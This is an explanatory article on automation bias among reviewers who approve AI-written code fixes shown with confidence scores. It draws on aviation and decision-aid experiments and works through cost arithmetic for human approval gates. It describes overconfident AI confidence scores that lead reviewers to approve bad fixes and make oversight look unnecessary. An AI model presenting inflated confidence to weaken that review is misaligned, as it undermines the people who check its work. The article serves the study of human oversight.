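# Automation bias when people approve AI-proposed code fixes that carry confidence scores

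## Automation bias, confidence scores and what an approval is worth

AI systems now write fixes for faulty code, and in many teams a person must approve each fix before it takes effect. The reviewer sees the proposed change, usually with an explanation of its purpose and, in some tools, a label giving the system's confidence that the change is correct. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself, which leads people to accept its errors or miss what it leaves out. Psychologists first studied it in aviation, long before AI systems could fix code.

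For example, suppose an online shop's program crashes when it calculates the average price of the items in an empty basket, because it divides by the number of items, which is zero. An AI tool proposes two new lines of code that return zero if the basket is empty. The screen shows them with the label "95% confident" and an Approve button. The reviewer can see that the fix will stop the crash, but not that another part of the program treats an average price of zero as a sign of a corrupted price list and closes the checkout. To discover this, the reviewer would have to find every place that uses the result, which might take half an hour, whereas pressing the button takes a second.

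### Patches, pull requests and approval gates

A patch is a proposed change to the text of a program, here usually one that repairs a fault. Programmers read it as a list of removed and added lines, with a little of the unchanged text around them. On sites such as GitHub, where many projects keep their code, contributors submit a patch as a pull request, which other people can read and comment on before anyone merges it into the project's official copy. During this reading, called code review, the reviewer asks whether the change does its job and whether it breaks something elsewhere. Automated tests normally run first, but they catch only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to test for.

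An approval gate is a step where a change or action cannot proceed until a person accepts it. Many projects make code review a gate by locking the merge button until a second person approves. Another example is a coding agent that asks permission before it deletes a file. Rubber-stamping is approving without doing the checking that the approval is supposed to certify. To an observer, it looks the same as approval after a careful read.

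Reviewers have always been able to approve code they only think they understand, but Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that AI makes this problem worse. Programmers who write a change themselves have to understand the code, or the change probably won't work. Reviewers of an AI-written change that has already passed its tests can approve it in the mistaken belief that they understand it. Language models also produce faulty code that looks plausible, whereas a human colleague's mistakes are often easier for a reviewer to spot. Spinellis bases this argument on general psychology and offers no measurements of reviewers.

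### Automation bias and justified trust

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* repeats a definition common in medical research, which describes automation bias as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation without checking it, or despite evidence against it. In an error of omission, a person fails to notice a problem because the machine did not point it out. Approving the empty-basket patch because of its label would be an error of commission. If the same faulty division were also in a second file, and the reviewer never looked for it because the tool had flagged only the first, that would be an error of omission. Spinellis gives a duplicated routine as an example of commission and a missing test as an example of omission.

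*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which eighty undergraduates worked through a simplified flight simulation, responding to gauges and to points on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six events out of 100, and the people who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for those without it. On six other occasions, the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted. The participants knew that the instruments were always accurate and that the aid was not, but they still followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives.

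The participants followed the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy, guessing that its directives were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Scepticism about a tool in general may therefore do little to make people check any one piece of its advice. The setting differs considerably from code review: the participants were students, the aid displayed no confidence score, and checking meant a glance at a gauge. Checking a patch takes far longer, which presumably makes it more tempting to skip. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency sets in when several tasks compete for the operator's attention, and most reviewers have code of their own to write.

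Following a machine's advice is often right, however. On the 88 events where the aid worked properly, Skitka's aided participants averaged 83.0 correct responses and the unaided ones 71.9. A reviewer who merges a fix after a quick look is not biased if the tool has a good record on fixes of that kind and a mistake would be easy to undo. This trust is justified because it depends on the record and the stakes, and because the reviewer abandons it when evidence contradicts the advice, as the evidence on the same screen did for Skitka's participants.

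*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to enable the people who oversee a high-risk AI system to remain aware of automation bias. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), that duty applies from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those tied to the product laws in Annex I. It therefore doesn't cover any code-repair tool yet, and will later cover only those that count as high-risk.

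### Over-reliance and under-reliance

A fix is right or wrong, and the reviewer accepts it or rejects it. That gives four outcomes.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Fix is right** | A good fix goes in | Under-reliance: a good fix is lost |
| **Fix is wrong** | Over-reliance: a bad fix goes in | A bad fix is stopped |

Over-reliance is accepting a machine suggestion that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting one that is right. Some studies use the terms over-compliance and under-compliance instead. The detection rate is the share of bad proposals that a reviewer stops, so it is calculated from the bottom row alone.

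*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, ten of which use this scheme or something close to it. The scheme's weakness is that it records outcomes but not how the person reached them. Somebody who accepts everything unread from a tool that is right 95% of the time will land in the top left cell 95% of the time. In most of the experiments, researchers therefore asked people for their own answer before showing them the AI's, then recorded who changed their mind. Another ten of the 22 use an approach that counts only the cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. This approach carries over poorly to patches, because reviewers have seldom written their own fix before seeing the AI's. Also, 20 of the 22 experiments used novices rather than specialists.

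### What "95% confident" would have to mean

A confidence score is a number or grade, shown with a machine's output, that is meant to say how likely the output is to be right. It is calibrated if it matches results. In symbols, for every value p that the score can take,

P(correct | score = p) = p.

This condition means that 95% of the fixes labelled 95% are right, 70% of those labelled 70% are right, and so on. Whether a score meets it depends partly on how the tool produces the score (some systems compute a probability, while others prompt the model for a confidence figure) and partly on what counts as "correct". The empty-basket patch is correct if it only has to stop the crash, but wrong if it has to keep the shop open.

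Suppose a tool gives each of 1,000 fixes a 95% confidence score. If the score is calibrated, 50 of the fixes are wrong. If the tool's true accuracy on these fixes is 80%, 200 are wrong, but the reviewer still sees the same 95% score.

People do not seem to notice miscalibrated confidence scores unaided. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had 126 people guess which city a photograph showed, with suggestions from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The confidence shown beside the suggestions averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. In the 80% group, only 26% of participants recognised that the AI was overconfident. They followed its wrong advice more often than the 70% group did, and its help raised their accuracy by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 11.9 in the 70% group. As in code-fix approval, participants saw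 a numerical score beside a suggestion they could accept or reject, but a photograph of a city has little in common with a patch. The 70% group's scores were also calibrated only on average, which is a weaker condition than the formula above.

A confidence score can be perfectly calibrated and still not help a reviewer find bad fixes. If a tool is right 95% of the time and labels every fix "95%", its scores are calibrated, but they don't help the reviewer find the 50 bad fixes in every 1,000. To be useful, the score has to be lower on the fixes that fail than on those that work. Such scores would let reviewers be calibrated too, meaning that their willingness to accept a fix would match how likely it is to be right.

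### Better judgement or a readier yes

A confidence label can make a reviewer better at telling good fixes from bad, for example by drawing attention to a doubtful one, or it can make the reviewer more willing to approve any fix, good or bad. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal against noise, distinguishes these two effects. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people overseeing AI.

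Let H be the share of right fixes that a reviewer accepts and F the share of wrong fixes that the same reviewer accepts. The detection rate is then 1 − F. The theory combines H and F into two measures:

sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity is zero when a reviewer accepts good and bad fixes at the same rate, and it grows as the two rates move apart. The criterion measures how much evidence the reviewer wants before accepting a fix. If it is negative, the reviewer leans towards accepting.

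A hypothetical reviewer first checks 1,000 fixes, 950 right and 50 wrong, without a label. Adding a label might then have two different effects.

| | Right fixes accepted (of 950) | Wrong fixes accepted (of 50) | Approval rate | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 800 | 25 | 82.5% | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Label brings a readier yes | 890 | 35 | 92.5% | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Label brings better judgement | 910 | 15 | 92.5% | 2.3 | −0.6 |

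The approval rate rises by ten points in both cases, but in one of them ten more bad fixes go in than before, and in the other ten fewer. A company that logs only clicks on Approve cannot tell which has happened. The approval rate equals pH + (1 − p)F, where p is the share of fixes that are right, H is the share of right fixes that the reviewer approves, and F is the share of wrong ones approved. With p at 0.95, a reviewer who stops every bad fix and one who stops none differ by at most five points in approval rate if they approve good fixes equally often, and ordinary variation in how often people approve good fixes can easily be larger than that. Raees and Papangelis make the same criticism of experiments that report only how often people agree with the AI. To separate H from F, someone has to know which fixes were bad, either by planting some or by following merged fixes until they fail.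 Following merged fixes misses faults that nobody notices and gives no information about the fixes that the reviewer rejected.

Some experimental evidence suggests that AI recommendations make people readier to say yes. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people word puzzles in which they had to judge whether a given theme was present among 16 words. Some worked alone and others had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy or in sensitivity, the ability to tell whether the theme was present. But people who received a recommendation had a lower criterion, meaning they needed less evidence to say that the theme was there. The shift was largest in the group that saw the recommendation together with explanations and uncertainty cues. Knowing more about the task improved sensitivity but made no difference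 to the criterion. The participants were lay people solving puzzles, and because the uncertainty cues came with explanations, the study cannot isolate the effect of a confidence score alone. It does show that people can become readier to say yes without a significant change in overall accuracy.

Approving more readily can also improve decisions. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models advice-taking in the same terms and finds that leaning towards acceptance improves the joint result when the AI is more accurate than the person. In the table above, the reviewer without a label makes the right decision on 825 of 1,000 fixes, while accepting every fix unread would be right on 950. If all mistakes were equally harmful, accepting everything would be better than using that reviewer. The case for keeping a reviewer depends on bad merges doing much more harm than anything else that can go wrong.

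### What a gate is worth

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose judging human oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. For an approval gate this reduces to simple arithmetic. Compare a gate with merging every fix automatically. A fraction 1 − p of the fixes are bad, the reviewer stops a fraction d of those (d is the detection rate), and each one stopped saves L, the extra cost of merging a bad fix over leaving it out. Every review costs c. Per fix, the gate is worth

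d(1 − p)L − c.

Suppose the confidence score is calibrated at p = 0.95, a bad merge takes L = 40 hours to repair, and a review takes half an hour. The expected repair time without review, (1 − p)L, is then 2 hours per fix. If the reviewer catches a share d of bad fixes, review saves a net 2d − 0.5 hours per fix, so it saves time only if d exceeds 25%. A reviewer who catches one bad fix in five uses more time than they save. If accuracy is above 98.75%, even a reviewer who catches every bad fix uses more time than they save, because the expected repair time per fix is less than the half hour spent on review.

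The result depends heavily on p, which teams often take from the label. Suppose reviewers catch one bad fix in five. At the label's figure of 95%, the gate loses 0.1 hours per fix, and a sensible manager would remove it. If the true accuracy is 80%, the same gate gains 1.1 hours per fix, or 1,100 hours over 1,000 fixes. An overconfident score can therefore do harm in two ways, by making reviewers less careful and by making them seem unnecessary. The other quantity, d, is harder to obtain because it has to be measured, as in work on the permission prompts of the coding agent Claude Code. A team that simply assumes its reviewers catch most bad fixes is assuming that the gate is worth keeping.

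Confidence scores that vary between fixes can reduce the time spent on review. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 fixes carry a calibrated score of 99% and the other 200 a calibrated score of 79%. The first group contains 8 bad fixes and the second 42, so overall accuracy is still 95%. If reviewers detect 50% of bad fixes, reviewing everything takes 500 hours and prevents 1,000 hours of damage. Reviewing only the 200 doubtful fixes takes 100 hours and prevents 840. This is the best argument for putting confidence scores on patches, but it requires scores that are calibrated and spread out.

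The formula overstates the value of a very quick look because it omits the approval's effect on everybody else. A glance takes only a few seconds, so almost any detection rate seems to justify it. But Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. If a team cuts back its tests because a person signs off every change, and that person only glances, the gate has a negative value that d, L and c don't capture.

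It also treats rejections as free. Some of the fixes that a reviewer turns down are good, and someone then has to write the repair again or live with the fault. If the reviewer rejects a fraction f of the good fixes and each such rejection costs R, the gate is worth

d(1 − p)L − f·p·R − c.

If R is 4 hours, the two reviewers with the 92.5% approval rate have opposite effects on the team's time. The reviewer whom the label made readier to approve stops 15 bad fixes, which saves 600 hours, but loses 240 hours by wrongly rejecting 60 good fixes and spends 500 hours reading. Over the 1,000 fixes, that is a net loss of 140 hours. The reviewer whom the label helped to tell good fixes from bad stops 35 bad fixes and wrongly rejects 40 good ones, for a net gain of 740 hours after the same reading time.

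The same two losses determine when a reviewer can reasonably rely on the score alone. If a fix has probability q of being right, accepting it loses (1 − q)L hours on average and rejecting it loses qR, so accepting is better when q is above L/(L + R). With L at 40 hours and R at 4, that threshold is about 91%. A reviewer with no time to look at the code does better to accept a fix labelled 95% if the label is calibrated, because accepting loses 2 hours on average and rejecting loses 3.8. If the tool's fixes are actually right only 80% of the time, accepting loses 8 hours on average and rejecting loses 3.2.

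## Pilots shown a decision aid's changing confidence

A confidence score that changed from case to case helped pilots in one flight simulator study. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave 30 instructor pilots a computer aid that advised them on ice building up on the aircraft. Half knew only how often the aid was right overall. The other half could also see its current confidence, and they stalled the aircraft less often. The study is relevant to code review because the pilots were experienced professionals deciding, one case at a time, whether to act on advice that was often wrong, though flying an iced aircraft has little in common with reading code.

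### Ice on the wing or ice on the tail

In a stall, air stops flowing smoothly over a wing, which then loses much of its lift. Ice makes a stall more likely on both the main wings and the tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back. A pilot normally recovers from a main-wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power, but from a tailplane stall by pulling back on the controls and raising the flaps. A pilot who confuses the two can make the stall worse.

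They are easy to confuse, partly because pilots often cannot see the tailplane. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports a survey of 386 regional airline pilots, 93% of whom relied mainly on looking for ice. Sarter and the engineers on that project were working on a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to infer the presence of ice from changes in how the aircraft flew.

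McGuirl and Sarter's aid was also a neural network. Each pilot flew 28 landing approaches in a motion simulator. According to Price (2012), in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, the 15 pilots in the "fixed" group knew only that the aid's overall reliability was 70%, while the 15 in the "updated" group had a graph of its confidence on the current trial and the four before it.

The updated group had significantly fewer ice-related stalls, and according to Price, the fixed group made twice as many errors on the main task. Pilots in the fixed group were more likely to follow wrong advice, especially when they were busy. Those in the updated group were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. The updated group also estimated the aid's accuracy better, even though the fixed group had the figure for its overall accuracy.

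McGuirl and Sarter's explanation is that pilots cannot use the aid's average accuracy to decide whether to trust it in a particular case. A pilot who knows only that the aid is right 70% of the time has the same figure on every approach, and so has no reason to act on its advice on one approach and question it on another.

The display also had a drawback. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, note that many of the pilots reported always rejecting low-confidence advice, even when it was right. This is under-reliance, and a score that separates good advice from bad imperfectly will always encourage some of it.

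It is also unclear how much attention the graph took up. The pilots had to watch a panel for an equipment failure, which occurred once per session, and every pilot in both groups missed it. McGuirl and Sarter took the equal results as a sign that the graph added no burden. Price objects that the task could not show a difference between the groups because everyone failed it.

Two features of the study's design limit how far its results apply to confidence scores on code fixes. McGuirl and Sarter defined system confidence as the system's accurate prediction of its own accuracy, so they did not test what happens when the score is too high. The graph also included recent trials, so the benefit may have come partly from seeing the trend and not just the current score.

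### What wrong advice cost

An earlier experiment by Sarter and Schroeder, which Bragg and colleagues summarise, shows how much harm the aid could do. Twenty-seven commercial pilots, in three groups of nine, each flew 20 approaches: eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. One group had no aid, another had a status display that showed where the ice was, and the third had a command display that showed what to do about it. Both displays were right 70% of the time.

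Pilots without an aid stalled on 30% of approaches. With an aid, they stalled on 18% when its information was right and on 89% when it was wrong. These figures combine the two kinds of display. Wrong information hurt performance more when it came as a command or when the icing condition was unfamiliar.

With these rates, one can estimate how reliable the aid had to be before it was better than nothing. If it is right on a share r of approaches, the expected stall rate is

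18r + 89(1 − r) per cent.

At r = 0.7 this comes to 39%, which is worse than the 30% for pilots with no aid. The two are equal when r is about 0.83. The estimate assumes that the aid's reliability wouldn't change how pilots react to right advice or to wrong advice, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

The same arithmetic shows why confidence for each case can be useful. Suppose the aid is right 95% of the time on half of the approaches and 45% of the time on the other half, so its average is still 70%. A pilot who can tell the halves apart uses the aid only on the reliable half. The expected stall rate is 22% on that half and 30% on the other, so the overall rate falls to 26%. A pilot who knows only the average would do best to ignore the aid.

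A ready-made patch resembles a command display. In the online shop example, the equivalent of a status display would be a report that the program crashes on an empty basket because it divides by zero. A programmer who starts from that report has to decide what the average price of no items should be, and may check how the rest of the program uses that average. A reviewer who is given a patch that returns zero doesn't have to make that decision, and may never notice that one was needed.

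Bragg and colleagues suggest that commands may be preferable when a pilot must respond to a problem at once, even at the risk of a wrong action. They favour status displays when there is more time or a wrong action would be very serious. Most code review fits the case for status displays, though a fix for a shop that is losing orders by the minute may be an exception. However, a pilot who follows a command still has to fly the manoeuvre, whereas a reviewer who accepts a patch has no more work to do. Rejecting a patch therefore means giving up finished work, which probably makes it harder to reject than a cockpit command.

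### Graded alarms and later tests

Engineers had tried something similar with graded alarms, which have three or more levels, such as "ok", "potentially too high" and "too high", instead of just on and off. Tatasciore and colleagues cite experiments in which graded alarms improved people's responses, presumably because they could better judge which alerts needed action.

Other experiments found less benefit. In Wickens and Colcombe's 2007 paper, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, 12 student pilots performed a steering task while watching for other aircraft, with an alert that was right 75% of the time. Adding a middle level for doubtful cases brought no overall benefit. The students responded faster with it when the steering was easy, but slower when it was hard. An earlier experiment by Sorkin and colleagues found almost the reverse,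 that graded alerts helped when the steering task was difficult. It is hard to predict from these results how a busy code reviewer would respond to a middle level.

The extra levels may not be what helps. *Do We Really Need More Stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2020) compared three-level and four-level alarms with two on-off alarms, one that went off at slight evidence and one that needed strong evidence. Compared with the easily triggered alarm, only the four-level alarm and the stricter on-off alarm made people better at telling real events from false ones. People also missed the fewest events with the strict alarm, although that alarm itself missed more than the others. A code-repair tool that hides its doubtful patches might therefore do as well as one that shows them with a low score.

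Graded alarms may also help less when checking is demanding, as it is when someone checks a patch properly. In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey let people check alarms against further information. When they made checking more demanding, graded alarms had no advantage over on-off ones.

Experiments that displayed a confidence figure have had similarly mixed results. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (2009), Spain and Bliss showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each, followed by an aid's confidence that the image contained a target. The scores were calibrated: 75% of the images scored 75% contained a target, and likewise for 50% and 25%. With clear images, the students reported a target on an average of 18.4 of 24 trials at the highest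 score and 8.2 at the lowest, so they were clearly using the scores. But they also reported a target in 63% of the empty images that carried the highest score, compared with 36% of empty images when they had no aid. Some of this increase is sensible, since a target is more likely at 75%, but it still means that more errors got through where the score was high.

Tatasciore and colleagues ran a closer test of whether calibrated labels help people catch bad advice. For each of 200 missions, 131 undergraduates chose between two uncrewed vehicles after seeing a recommendation that was right 75% of the time. About half of the students also saw a confidence label. Recommendations labeled "highly confident" were right 90% of the time and those labeled "somewhat confident" were right 60% of the time, and the students knew what the labels meant.

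| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 88% | 73% |
| Labelled "somewhat confident" | 87% | 74% |
| Labelled "highly confident" | 91% | 64% |

Overall, the labels made no difference to how well the students told right advice from wrong (sensitivity was 1.98 with labels and 1.99 without). On the doubtful missions, students with labels rejected hardly more of the wrong advice than people without them, and on the confident missions they rejected noticeably less. This loss barely affected the overall result because only a fifth of the wrong recommendations carried the "highly confident" label.

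Accepting all the "highly confident" recommendations unread would have been right 90% of the time. Judging by their acceptance and rejection rates, the students were right on about 88% of those missions. The label could have saved them effort without reducing accuracy, if they had been willing to stop checking and if every error mattered equally. For a code reviewer, merging a bad fix is usually much worse than rejecting a good one, so the drop in how often students rejected wrong recommendations is the more worrying figure.

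Tatasciore and colleagues also cite two studies by Bartlett and McCarley, in which people used a decision aid to judge whether an image had more blue or orange dots. Showing the aid's confidence as a numeric rating, as odds such as 39 to 1, or as a percentage did not improve their use of the aid. Price studied people choosing prescription drug plans with a decision aid and found no benefit from displaying its confidence, whether as a facial expression or in another form, compared with a group that saw no confidence display. Price recommends including such a control group before building a display, since accurate confidence is difficult to produce.

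### From the cockpit to code review

Only the pilots clearly gained, which may be because they could change their response partway through. A pilot could try one response, feel the aircraft fail to recover and switch to another within the same approach, whereas the students made a single choice and then learned whether it was right. Low confidence on the display then gave the pilot good reason to suspect the advice. The updated group switched responses more readily, which fits this explanation, although no experiment has tested it directly.

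Code review is closer to the students' task, and usually has worse feedback. After approving the empty-basket patch, the reviewer sees that the crash has stopped. The closed checkout may be noticed only weeks later, as a drop in sales, and the person who investigates the drop may never trace it to the patch. Automated tests give quick feedback, but they normally run before the review.

Better feedback might not prevent over-reliance. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, had 80 students sort good products from faulty ones with an aid that was either better or worse at the task than they were. Half of the students learned after every decision whether they had been right. This feedback helped them make fuller use of the better aid, but it did not stop them following the worse one. Code reviewers might therefore still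 rely too much on a poor tool even if they were told about every bad merge they had approved.

The pilots also had a known alternative. If the advice for one kind of stall looked wrong, they could use the standard recovery for the other. A reviewer who doubts a patch knows only that this change may be bad, and someone has to write another patch or the fault stays.

This affects whether reviewers should copy the pilots who rejected all low-confidence advice. In the earlier example, 158 of the 200 fixes with a calibrated score of 79% are good and 42 are bad. If a bad merge causes 40 hours of damage and rejecting a good fix wastes 4 hours of work, rejecting all 200 avoids 1,680 hours of damage and wastes 632 hours of work, so the pilots' rule is better than accepting them all unread. If a bad merge causes only 10 hours of damage, the rule avoids 420 hours of damage and still wastes 632 hours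 of work, so it is worse than accepting them all.

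## Confidence scores beside AI predictions

The pilots who saw an aid's changing confidence could try the other stall recovery when its advice looked wrong. In most later experiments, people had only their own judgement to rely on. They made a prediction, saw the AI's prediction, sometimes with a confidence score, and decided whether to switch. Like patch reviewers, they accepted or rejected a finished answer, but most were members of the public doing tasks that take seconds.

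### Predicting strangers' incomes

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in 1994 census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and marital status, along with how many out of ten people with each characteristic earned more than $50,000. After 20 practice cases, they did 40 more, gaining five cents for each right final answer and losing two for each wrong one.

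The experiment varied whether participants saw the AI's confidence, whether they saw its prediction before deciding to use it, and whether the AI's input included the person's marital status. This made eight groups of nine people. The score appeared as a frequency, such as "8 times out of 10", and the researchers checked that it matched the model's results. They chose cases so that each confidence band, from 50–60% up to 90–100%, appeared equally often.

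The main measure was how often participants took the AI's prediction when it differed from their own or, when the prediction was hidden, how often they let the AI decide. Without a score, this rate stayed about the same however confident the AI was. With a score, participants relied on the AI much more often when its confidence was above 80%, but the score made little difference below that. Showing the score therefore made reliance follow confidence, as it should when scores are calibrated. This happened even when participants could not see the AI's prediction.

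The final answers were about as accurate with confidence scores as without them. On their own, participants were right 65% of the time and the AI 75% of the time. Participants were no more accurate than the AI on its low-confidence cases, where the researchers had expected human judgement to help most. The sample was large enough to show the change in switching, but it was small and could have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

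### When a person can improve on an unsure AI

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for the participants. Simple arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose a person takes the AI's answer whenever its score is above some cut-off and otherwise keeps their own. Then

joint accuracy = AI's accuracy + s(h − a),

where s is the share of cases below the cut-off, h is the person's accuracy on those cases and a is the AI's. The gain is positive only if h is greater than a. In the income experiment, people were less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence, although the gap was narrower at the low end. At the high end, extra switching could not add much because the person and the AI seldom disagreed.

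A confidence score therefore helps only if the person can do better than the AI on the cases where the AI is unsure, which requires the two to make different mistakes. Someone who is less accurate than the AI on average can still help by overriding it only when they have a good reason, but then the benefit comes more from the reason than from the score. Zhang and colleagues tried to give participants such a reason by withholding marital status, the most informative fact, from one version of the AI, but this made no significant difference to how often participants switched. That version was only one percentage point less accurate than the full one, so knowing marital status may not have given participants much of an advantage.

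In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found a task on which people did better than an AI when the AI's confidence was low. A fact-checking AI built at Google DeepMind and a pool of online raters each judged 1,918 AI-written sentences. The AI was right on 87.7% of them and the raters' majority vote on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the raters were right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. The formula gives a gain of 280/1,918 × 10.8, or about 1.6 points, from handing those sentences to the raters, and doing so raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

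The raters in that comparison worked without seeing the AI's answer, so the gain came from using the score to divide the work. When Jain and colleagues showed raters the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence, the raters relied on the AI too much. Jain and colleagues also chose the cut-off that did best on the same 1,918 sentences, which probably inflates the result a little.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, divided the work in a similar way on a harder mix of questions and gained almost nothing. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% correctly, lay raters 49.9%, and the best combination 69.3%. On a test set of 122 questions where the model was least confident, it still beat the raters by 37.7% to 28.4%. The raters were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so always choosing correctly between them would have raised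 accuracy to only about 78%. The confidence scores were also a poor way to find those questions, because the model was about as confident when wrong as when right. Xu and colleagues note that experts might have done better than lay raters.

People also have to know when to prefer their own answer. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, a 2025 card-game experiment, participants used an AI's confidence scores to help them guess the colour of a card drawn from a partly hidden pile. How much the scores could help depended on how closely the AI's confidence matched the participants' own. Adjusting the scores to improve the match slightly improved participants' results.

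### Scores that run too high or too low

The income experiment used calibrated scores. The city-photo experiment by Li and colleagues also tested scores that were too high or too low, using an AI that was right 70% of the time whatever confidence it showed. For each photograph, participants picked one of three American cities, saw the AI's choice and score, and then gave a final answer. They did ten practice photographs and then 30 more without learning whether they were right. In a second experiment, another 126 people did the same task but first read whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They also got feedback on the practice photographs and saw the AI's overall accuracy on them.

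| Average score shown | Told about calibration | Switched to wrong advice | Did not switch to right advice | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 |
| 70% | No | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 |
| 80% | No | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 |
| 60% | Yes | 32.1% | 80.3% | 7.0 |
| 70% | Yes | 29.1% | 72.7% | 12.5 |
| 80% | Yes | 31.6% | 80.4% | 8.0 |

The figures for not switching to correct advice look very high because they appear to include people who had already chosen the same city as the AI, so only the differences between groups are informative. Among participants who knew nothing about the calibration, inflated scores increased over-reliance but did not change under-reliance. Scores that were too low increased under-reliance but did not change over-reliance. Both kinds of miscalibration lowered accuracy by about five points.

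People scored 65.1% on these photographs without help. Adding each group's gain to that figure gives about 77% for the calibrated group, which is better than the AI alone, and about 72% for the other two groups. People and the AI evidently made different mistakes, unlike in the income task. But no group saw the AI's advice without a score, so the experiment shows that calibrated scores are better than miscalibrated ones, not whether they are better than no score.

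In both miscalibrated groups, the warning raised the share of people who recognised what was wrong with the scores from under 30% to about 75%. With the overconfident AI, it also cut over-reliance by about ten points, but under-reliance rose by seven, and participants' decisions did not become significantly more accurate. Participants seem to have discounted the AI's advice as a whole instead of subtracting roughly ten points from each score, which would have been the sensible response. Their trust in the AI's predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale, although its accuracy had not changed.

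Longer practice works better, at least in a simple task. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's judgement of which colour had more dots and its confidence. Participants had to say whether the AI was right, and got immediate feedback. The two colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could only do well by learning what the scores meant. Over 50 trials, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten to 87% in the last ten with an overconfident AI, and from 62% to 88% with an underconfident one.

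Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a formula. If the AI shows confidence c, the participant gives it a chance v of being right, where

log[v/(1 − v)] = b + w · log[c/(1 − c)].

The number b stands for general trust in the AI, and w for how strongly the participant responds to its score. Each time the outcome differs from what the participant expected, both numbers shift in proportion to the difference. Participants were somewhat too trusting at first, treating a score of 50% as if it meant about 65%. Lowering b corrects for an overconfident AI. When high scores meant that the AI was probably wrong, participants needed a negative w, which was much harder to learn. By the end, 44% of them had still not learned to use those scores well.

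This task was unusually easy to learn from because the AI was wrong half the time, participants got feedback after every trial, and the confidence scores distinguished correct predictions from incorrect ones so well that a perfect observer would have been right 97% of the time.

### Clinicians reading breast scans

In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) had 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. They classified ten images without help, ten with the AI's suggestion, and three more sets of ten that added the AI's probabilities and, later, the suspected location of the tumour. The AI was 81% accurate overall. The researchers counted its confidence as high if its top probability was at least 90%, and low otherwise.

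Compared with suggestions that had no score, low confidence scores reduced the clinicians' agreement with the AI by 0.19 points and their trust in it by 0.16, both on five-point scales. Clinicians shown low scores also took longer to make a diagnosis. High scores raised trust by 0.10 points, which was not statistically significant, though the paper's abstract describes a substantial increase. High scores also lowered diagnostic accuracy by a reported 1.5 percentage points, which the researchers attribute to over-reliance.

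The accuracy result is unreliable because two figures in the table of results were probably swapped. The table shows that clinicians' accuracy fell by 1.5 points with high confidence scores, which was statistically significant, and by 8.7 points with low scores, which was not. On the other three outcomes, the estimates for high and low confidence were about equally precise, and if that holds for accuracy too, the larger fall should be the significant one. If the sizes of the falls were swapped, high confidence scores reduced accuracy by 8.7 points. If the significance values were swapped instead, only the fall with low scores was significant, and the evidence for over-reliance disappears.

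Rezaeian and colleagues showed every clinician the suggestions without scores before those with scores, so practice or tiredness could account for some of the differences. Images on which the AI is unsure are also likely to be hard, and clinicians might have spent longer on them even without a score. The study did not show the same images with and without scores in random order, which would have separated the effect of the scores from that of image difficulty.

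### Scores next to explanations

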